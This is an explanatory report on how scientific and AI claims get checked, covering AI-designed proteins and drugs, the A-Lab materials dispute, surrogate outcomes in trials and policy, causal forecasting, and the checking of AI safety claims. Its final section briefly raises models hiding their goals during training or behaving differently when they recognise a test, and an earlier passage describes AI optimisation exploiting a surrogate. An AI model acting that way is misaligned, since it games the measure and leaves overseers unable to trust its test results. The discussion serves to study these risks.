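A protein can bind its target and still do nothing useful. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a contest that tested function more directly. CAR-T therapy gives a patient's immune cells a protein that recognises a chosen marker on diseased cells. Teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 designs for the part of this protein that recognises the marker, and the organisers put the designs into immune cells to find which ones made the cells multiply when the marker was present.

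Only 707 designs, or 5.9%, passed, and team hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The organisers identified features that would have nearly doubled the success rate if teams had used them to filter designs. They found those features after seeing the results, so a new contest would be a fairer test of the filter.

Even this test was done only in cells. Adaptyv lists the questions that remain once a protein is shown to bind its target, each harder to test than the one before: whether factories can make the protein reliably, whether it has the intended effect in cells and in miniature organs grown from them, and whether it is safe and effective in animals and people.

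### Contests with hidden answers

A model can score well on old laboratory results because they were in its training data. Blind contests prevent this by using answers that no entrant has access to.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Entrants receive only the amino-acid sequences and predict the shapes. The main score is

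(P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the experiments themselves. CASP is an unusually economical check because the laboratories were going to determine the structures anyway.

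The organisers of CACHE, a similar contest for drug-like molecules, have to pay to find out which predictions are right. In its first challenge, 23 teams picked 1,955 purchasable compounds that they expected to bind LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. The organisers bought and tested them, and 73 (3.7%) showed binding. The teams then chose similar compounds for a second round. By the end, two different types of test had confirmed binding for only seven chemical families, all of it weak, so the first round alone would have made the contest look considerably more successful.

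Claude's results were not blind in this sense. Six of its targets had appeared in earlier contests, and its reading list included reports or results from four of them. Claude's hit rate was clearly higher than the contest entries' on four of the six targets and statistically indistinguishable from theirs on the other two. Adaptyv, which sells these tests, describes Claude as more than three times as successful as previous entrants on one of those two, the enzyme 15-PGDH, based on one binder out of 30 for Claude and one out of 106 for the entrants.

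### Research agents that write whole reports

Some AI systems propose hypotheses and interpret data as well as designing molecules. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, described one in *Robin* (2025). Robin searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested drugs that might help cells in the retina clear debris. People ran the experiments and Robin analysed the data. One of the drugs, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, increased this clearing in cultured cells. That supports part of the hypothesis but doesn't show that the drug preserves sight.

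A successor, Kosmos, works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and produces a report with many separate claims. For *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from its reports. They judged 79.4% accurate overall, but the rate depended heavily on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
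| Claims about published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 57.9% |

The checkers could repeat an analysis or read a cited paper, but an interpretation often goes beyond both. Readers also value interpretations most in such a report. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each type, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. The expert ratings are also provisional, because only new experiments can settle some interpretations.

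### Connecting models directly to laboratories

When an AI system uses test results to choose the next experiment, the speed of the laboratory limits how fast it learns. If designing a batch takes one day and testing it takes three weeks, the system can complete about 16 rounds a year. With GenScript's four-day test, it could complete 73.

In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds automated laboratories, connected an OpenAI agent to Ginkgo's robots to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the agent cut the cost of producing protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Adaptyv uses the same technique to produce designs for testing, so if the saving carries over to other proteins, it would also lower the cost of checking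 AI-designed proteins.

This task suits a closed loop well because the laboratory could directly measure the quantity of interest, the cost per unit of protein, and the agent didn't have to rely on a distant proxy. A loop that optimises binding could run just as fast but produce proteins that are useless as medicines.

Automated laboratories still need people. When a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, its robots can't always recover, and a graduate student may have to log in remotely to fix the problem. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AI agent, AutoLabs, turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work, but it still needs an expert to supervise it (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*).

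### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is also the best-known case of an automated check that needed checking. In November 2023, its team announced that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted, in 17 days without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explained in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the targets came from databases of calculated structures. AI models proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction.

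A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compared each sample's pattern with the one expected for the target material and estimated how much of the sample was that material. The A-Lab counted the attempt as a success if the estimate was more than half.

Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly objected to the analysis. He and colleagues at Princeton then went through the results one by one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the laboratory had classed as full successes:

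| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered material, with no evidence of the order | 24 |
| The material was already in a standard database | 3 |

The most common problem is mistaking a familiar disordered material for a new ordered one. In a disordered material, two kinds of metal atom occupy the same set of crystal positions at random, whereas in an ordered material each kind has its own positions. The mistake can occur because databases of calculated structures contain only ordered versions, which are easier to compute.

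One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have its magnesium and nickel atoms in an ordered arrangement, which would add a peak to the diffraction pattern at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were probably variants of a lead-antimony compound known since the 1980s.

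More fundamentally, the critics objected that the A-Lab's method only checked for evidence that the target was present. To show that a material is new, a chemist also has to rule out known materials that would produce the same X-ray diffraction pattern.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024).

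Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, more than two years after the original paper. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also re-analysed the patterns by hand. They removed one material that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this work. The original paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

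The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. That standard answers the critics' most common objection to the claim that the lab made the material, but it means giving up the claim of discovery. Because a known disordered material now counts as a success, a success is little evidence of whether the predicted ordered structure can exist. The two sides still disagree about the poor fits. The A-Lab team says no satisfactory fit is possible without the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues found that known materials explained several patterns better.

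The robots produced the results in 17 days, but specialists took more than two years to settle which claims to keep. More robots would not have sped up that process much, because the slow steps were expert analysis, argument and peer review.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

What matters most for a medicine is its effect on patients. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit and a suitable dose, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, phase 1 typically lasts several months, phase 2 lasts several months to two years, and phase 3 lasts one to four years.

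Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 completed phase 1 trials, which is better than the industry's usual record. In phase 2 they counted 4 out of 10, about the same as usual, but with so few trials the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The figures suggest that AI may be good at finding molecules that people tolerate, but they don't yet show that it is better at finding effective ones.

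One of the clearest mid-stage results is for rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, and lung capacity over 12 weeks is an early proxy for survival. Insilico selected the molecule in early 2021, after searching for about 18 months, but did not publish these results until June 2025.

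Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further in clinical trials. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had worked better than a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Its designers used machine learning but also relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

Other results have been disappointing. Recursion used AI to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and the company dropped the programme in 2025.

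Automation can speed up molecule design, DNA and protein production, and data analysis. It can also run many tests at once. Recursion's robots, for example, can carry out up to 2.2 million experiments a week. But cells still need time to grow, animals need time to develop a disease or recover from it, and a trial that measures patients after a year takes at least a year, even if adding clinics speeds up recruitment.

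The effect on total development time can therefore be modest. According to Scientific American, Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster. If finding a candidate normally took three years and the trials took six, that speedup would cut the total from nine years to eight and a quarter.

Choosing better candidates could help more. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, complains that drug developers fail 90% of the time. At that rate, a company tries an average of ten candidates for each success. If AI doubled the success rate, the average would fall to five. Showing that AI has done this will take many completed trials, each lasting years.

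## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes in medicine and policy

The final result of a drug trial can take years, so drug developers often use a *surrogate outcome*, a proxy measured early in the same process that later produces the outcome of interest. For example, a blood test can stand in for survival, and a school test score for adult earnings. Statisticians have worked out when this is safe, and a few studies have followed people long enough to show how well it works. Medical or policy advice from AI models raises the same problem, because its effects can take just as long to appear.

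### Prentice's condition

A surrogate can be strongly correlated with an outcome and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a stricter standard. Once someone knows a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

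P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. If the condition holds, the death rate under any treatment is an average of the death rates at each level of the surrogate, weighted by how many patients reach that level.

Suppose 20% of cancer patients whose tumours disappear die within two years, compared with 60% of the rest. Drug A makes the tumour disappear in half of patients and drug B in a quarter. If the condition holds, these death rates apply to both drugs, so 40% of patients on drug A will die and 50% of those on drug B. The drug that eliminates more tumours then also saves more lives. But if drug A's toxicity adds 15 percentage points to every patient's risk of death, 55% will die, and drug B is better. Prentice gives life-threatening toxicity as an example of how a treatment can affect survival other than through the tumour.

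The condition is hard to meet even with a carefully chosen surrogate. Prentice discusses using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that other breast cancers almost never kill, and narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after such a diagnosis.

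A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could help compare anti-smoking lessons, but not pills meant to prevent lung cancer in people who smoke.

### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also save lives.

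Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The researchers randomly assigned only these patients, who had all already responded well on the surrogate, to receive the drug or a placebo.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

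The extra beats did predict a higher risk of death, so the surrogate met that requirement, but it failed Prentice's main condition. If that condition had held, eliminating patients' extra beats would have moved them into a lower-risk group and could only have reduced deaths. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way. They even increased the type of death they were supposed to prevent. Among patients on the drugs, 4.5% died from an irregular heartbeat or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo.

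The monitor accurately showed whether the drugs suppressed extra beats. Counting deaths in a randomised trial revealed the drugs' harm within a year, which a more precise monitor or more recordings would not have done.

### Combining early measures into an index

One surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from a new experiment, which records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The other comes from people whose late outcomes are already available, and it need not include anyone's treatment. The method has four steps:

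1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome of each person in the new experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Average the predictions separately for the treated group and the control group.
4. Subtract the control group's average from the treated group's to estimate the long-term effect.

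Suppose a school programme raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, each mathematics point is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The programme's estimated effect on the chance of finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. No hidden factor may influence both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. The early measures together must meet Prentice's condition. The link between early measures and late outcomes must be the same in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two sets of data alone.

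Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job assistance programme that California ran in the 1980s for people on welfare. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. Records covered the next 36 quarters, or nine years, over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later records and tried to recover this figure from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites as the older data.

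| Early quarters used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Six quarters of data were enough for the index to come close to the true effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded. The index accounted for the fading because its model was fitted to data from the other sites on how early employment relates to employment over nine years.

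The close match depends on assumptions that only the full records could test. With six quarters of early measures, knowing who was in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction of later employment, as Prentice's condition requires. With only one quarter, it added 5.2 points. The comparability assumption failed, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the treated and control groups are compared, but one that varied with the early measures could have biased the estimate.

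Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of effects consistent with six quarters of data when the assumptions are relaxed. If Prentice's condition might fail, the true effect could be from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. If only comparability might fail, it could be from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from the assumptions. The method saves time only for later programmes, since someone had to follow the people at the other sites for nine years. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that future studies can reuse them.

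A reanalysis of the Californian data, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), found that the index came closer to the truth when it covered more quarters and included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. More data may not help if the early measures respond differently to the treatment. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the standard method substantially underestimated the four-year effects of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Trainees earned less at first because they were in class instead of at work. Among other people, low earnings often reflect lower skills and so predict low earnings later, and the index wrongly applied this pattern to the trainees.

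### A benefit that took twenty years to find

Early measures can also miss a benefit. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in very poor areas of five cities. A lottery gave some families vouchers to rent homes in areas with little poverty. Others received ordinary housing vouchers or no voucher.

Sanbonmatsu, Kling and colleagues (2006), in *Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, tested more than 5,000 of the children four to seven years after the lottery. They expected higher scores, especially among the youngest, but found no significant effect at any age. Later evaluations found no effect on the earnings of adults or older children either. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) write in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* that some people concluded that neighbourhoods matter little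 for economic success.

Chetty and colleagues then used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Children who were under 13 at the lottery and whose families won a voucher for a low-poverty area earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of these families used the voucher, and for the children whose families did, the estimated gain was $3,477 a year, or 31%. Children aged 13 to 18 at the lottery gained nothing and may have lost slightly, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships.

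The same records show why earlier researchers missed the gain. Each row of the table estimates the effect of being offered the low-poverty voucher.

| Children included | Earnings measured | Effect on yearly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the lottery | At 24 or older, 2008–2012 | $1,624 | $662 |
| All ages | At 24 or older, 2008–2012 | $303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at the lottery | At 24 or older, 2008 only | $1,841 | $1,340 |
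| Under 13 at the lottery | At 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

In 2008 the estimate was already large, but too few of the younger children had grown up for it to be distinguishable from chance. The move had no visible effect on test scores or on earnings before age 22, so a surrogate index built on test scores or teenage earnings would probably have predicted little or no benefit.

Researchers who search enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance, but Chetty and colleagues had predicted the pattern by age from separate data on more than five million families. They also simulated the voucher lottery 5,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the simulations produced equally strong results in any of 12 subgroups. Their estimate of a $302,000 gain in lifetime earnings is less certain because they assumed that a 31% advantage in people's twenties would last throughout their careers. That estimate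 also uses an early measure in place of a late one.

### How often early results mislead

These cases are famous partly because they are surprising, so they don't show how often surrogates fail. Online companies have more systematic experience, since the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months.

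Two months is short compared with nine years. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop experiments that look bad, so they learn less about how well early measures predict harm, which is what a doctor or safety reviewer most needs to know.

Reversals between early and late results tend to occur in particular kinds of experiment, such as those on content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more than a comparison group after three months. Facebook switched off some of its quality measures for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. In both experiments, early activity was higher with lower-quality content.

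### Why policy advice is harder to check

In the job assistance and housing experiments, researchers could eventually learn the right answer because a control group showed what would have happened otherwise. But much policy advice concerns a decision that a whole country makes once. With no control group, people never learn what the alternative would have done.

The example of Norway and the European Union shows how this affects forecasts. Suppose a government wants to know about unemployment in 2040. It could ask an AI model three different questions:

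- A *forecast* gives the chance that unemployment will be above 6%.
- A *conditional forecast* gives that chance if Norway is in the Union by the end of 2036.
- A *causal forecast* gives the difference that joining would make.

The last two can point in opposite directions. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe slump before Norway decides, and a slump would make Norway much more likely to join. The table gives made-up probabilities.

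| | Chance that Norway joins | Chance of high unemployment if it joins | Chance of high unemployment if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| No slump | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

Joining lowers Norway's chance of high unemployment by 5 percentage points whether or not there is a slump. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are 37% if Norway joins and about 15% if it stays out, because four-fifths of the cases in which it joins follow a slump. A minister who read these forecasts as advice would reject a policy that helps. The ordinary forecast of 17.5% doesn't show the effect of joining either.

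The three forecasts also differ in whether anyone can score them. The ordinary forecast resolves in 2040. The conditional forecast for joining resolves only if Norway joins, which has a 10% chance in this example. The causal forecast never resolves, because Norway can't both join and stay out.

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a way to build a causal forecast from conditional ones. The forecaster gives separate probabilities for a slump and for no slump, compares joining with staying out in each case, and averages the differences. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI model. The result is right only if the list includes every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome.

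In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch limits its causal forecasts to cases with one decision-maker, who shares all the relevant context and will soon make a choice that is hard to reverse. Under those conditions, learning which option the person chose should reveal little else about the world, so a conditional forecast comes close to a causal one. A foundation deciding whether to fund a project may qualify, but a national referendum does not, because millions of people decide and their reasons may be connected to the outcome.

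### Testing AI on conditional and causal questions

AI models now match top human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but there is little evidence about how well they answer conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed to misunderstand what a condition was. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement, but in 2026 they thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a new test.

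To check a causal forecast, researchers need a world they can run twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which simulated nations grow, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the current state of a game and answers questions about its future. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers. For a causal question, they can load the same saved game twice, change one thing in one copy, and compare the outcomes.

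The result of a single pair of games would mostly reflect luck, so a good test needs many pairs. Suppose a nation survives in 60 of 100 games when it receives a new technology and in 45 of 100 when it doesn't. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Running 1,000 games of each kind would cut the standard error to about 2. The game also allows questions about rare events and distant dates, which would otherwise take decades to resolve.

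Freeciv's rules are fixed and much simpler than a real economy's, so a model's score in the game may be weak evidence of how well it would predict the effects of a new tax. The game is better suited to comparing how well a model answers the three kinds of question. If a model does well on ordinary forecasts but badly on causal ones about the same games, its ordinary forecasting record is a poor reason to trust its policy advice.

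### Predicting social experiments

Randomised experiments on people measure causal effects directly, without a simulation. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. In such an experiment, researchers might show some people a message about a policy and compare their opinions with those of people who did not see it. GPT-4, now an old model, simulated how people would respond. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which it could not have read about in training.

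In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) later trained a model directly on such data, using 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the distribution of people's real answers than before training.

This is stronger evidence of causal prediction than a record of ordinary forecasts, because random assignment establishes the true effect. But a high correlation shows only that a model ranks effects well. The correlation would be the same if every predicted effect were twice the true size, and a government that used those predictions to compare benefits with costs could make an expensive mistake.

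The experiments also mostly measure what people say minutes after reading something. A model that perfectly predicted the children's test scores in Moving to Opportunity would have wrongly suggested that the policy had no benefit, because the scores did not improve.

### Searching for new ways to move a surrogate

Like any other proxy, a surrogate can fail if a model learns to exploit it during training. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisers who use clicks as a surrogate for sales. People who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. If one extra click in ten leads to a sale, a misleading advertisement that attracts 1,000 extra clicks will appear to produce 100 sales, although it may produce none. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate helps, but the advertiser may find a way to increase that too without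 increasing sales.

A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave a similar example. In past experiments, people who were more active after 7 days were also more active after 60. A team could exploit this by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity at day 7 without creating the lasting interest it used to indicate. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind as those used to validate it. Prentice made the same point about blood pressure and cholesterol drugs. The problem also applies to AI training, because training keeps producing new kinds of model behavior, which are like new kinds of treatment.

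A surrogate can pass a test on randomly chosen cases and still fail when an AI system searches for the options that score highest on it. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 job programmes and scores them by employment after six quarters. In 990 of them, early gains last. The other ten push people into temporary jobs, which raises early employment more than any of the 990 but has no lasting effect. If researchers follow 50 programmes chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that they include none of the ten, and the surrogate will then look perfect. But if the system recommends the ten programmes with the highest scores, it will pick all ten that have no lasting effect.

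As with the protein designs discussed earlier, researchers have to test the surrogate on options the system itself selects. Sigerson and colleagues report that even a few long experiments are very useful for checking a surrogate. If the final outcome takes nine years, researchers can also check predictions for the years in between, as Athey and colleagues suggest. In the example, if the temporary jobs ended within two years, employment would fall short of the prediction, and the researchers could stop using the surrogate seven years before the final results arrived.

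## How claims in AI safety research get checked

The harms that AI safety researchers want to prevent are rare or would come from AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers often can't count outcomes the way doctors testing a drug can eventually count deaths. Some safety claims are still about as easy to check as a software patch.

### Four kinds of claim

The table sorts safety claims by what would settle them. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates.

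| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it | Checking cost | Feedback latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on a benchmark | "This training method halves the rate of harmful answers on a public test" | Running the test again | A few expert hours and $100–$10,000 of computing (est.) | Hours to days (est.) |
| How a network works | "This neuron mixes two unrelated concepts" | Experiments that predict or alter what the network does | 50–1,000 expert hours (est.) | Weeks for one experiment (est.), but years for researchers to agree |
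| Argument about future systems | "More capable models will hide their goals during training" | Building such systems and studying them | 10–200 expert hours to review the argument (est.) | Years, perhaps never |
| Safety of a deployed model | "This model will not cause serious harm" | Serious harm would refute it, but nothing confirms it quickly | 500–5,000 expert hours (est.) | Unknown |

An easy check settles only the specific claim it tests. Rerunning a test can confirm that a model gives fewer harmful answers on that test, but not that it will do so when people phrase their requests differently. Claims about a deployed model usually depend on other kinds of claims too. For example, a company might cite low scores on tests of dangerous skills and argue that a model without those skills couldn't do much damage. That argument could be wrong even if the scores are correct.

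### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the tasks it receives, and someone tests it on n independent tasks. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Three hundred tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If a person spent five minutes reading each result, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years for one full-time reader. Automated graders are much faster, but they make errors too, and a grader that misses half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed.

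A model that meets the standard of one failure in a million can also fail during testing. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. The standard may also not be strict enough. At a rate of one in a million, the 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic ran with a filter switched off would have included about 133 failures.

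The formula also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a program produces three million prompts by filling in names and places in 1,000 templates, and the template alone determines whether the model fails. The tests then amount to only 1,000 independent trials, which put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

More importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those tested. Suppose one real conversation in 100,000 has a feature that never appears in the tests, and the model fails whenever that feature is present. The model will pass any number of tests and still fail ten times per million conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, adding more tests of the same kind would never reveal the difference.

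In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly overcame the limits of testing a small number of prompts. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a bad answer, even if the model usually answered it well. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added prompts, which let them forecast bad behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, so a few thousand prompts could provide information about a few million. But the forecast assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones.

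### One claim about networks, from 2020 to 2026

*Interpretability* researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Their explanations could reveal dangers that behavioural tests miss, but researchers need a way to check whether an explanation is correct. The history of one explanation shows how long that checking can take.

In 2020 a group including Nick Cammarata described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image recognition model, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers came to call such neurons *polysemantic*, or having several meanings. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models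 may not be so opaque after all*.

If single neurons are the wrong unit, combinations of them might work better. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together could mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together mean "chair". A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that looks for such combinations, called features. It takes the list of neuron activations, x, and computes

features = max(0, A × x + a)

reconstruction = B × features + b

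Here A and B are tables of numbers, and a and b are lists of numbers, all of which training adjusts to minimise

(size of x − reconstruction)² + λ × sum of the features

The first term rewards features that preserve the information in x. The second keeps all but a few features at zero for any piece of text, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Researchers could easily measure how accurate the reconstruction was and how few features were active. They also asked people or AI models to guess what each feature meant and scored the guesses. These measures are all proxies for whether the features describe how the model works. Good early results on them attracted tens of millions of dollars to the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

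The proxies turned out to be weak. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, scored broadly the same as those trained on trained networks. Different teams found different sets of features in the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether the features were useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The probe worked better and needed less compute. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed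 about half of the performance gap. The team reduced its work on the method but kept it as a tool, partly because it had helped find faults in datasets.

This check was much more informative than the earlier proxies, because a detector's answers can be right or wrong. But it came about a year and a half after the excitement of 2023, and it tested only one use. A tool that is poor at detecting harmful prompts might still be good for discovering unexpected behaviour.

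In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. The misreading, if it was one, lasted six years because the standard explanation seemed good enough that nobody checked it, even though checking would have taken almost no work.

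Cammarata also made a preliminary audit of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". According to the essay, as quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of the poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The new estimate for GPT-2 XL is that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Random error in a sample that size is about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, so the increase from the earlier estimate of 1.7% partly reflects a change of method and definition.

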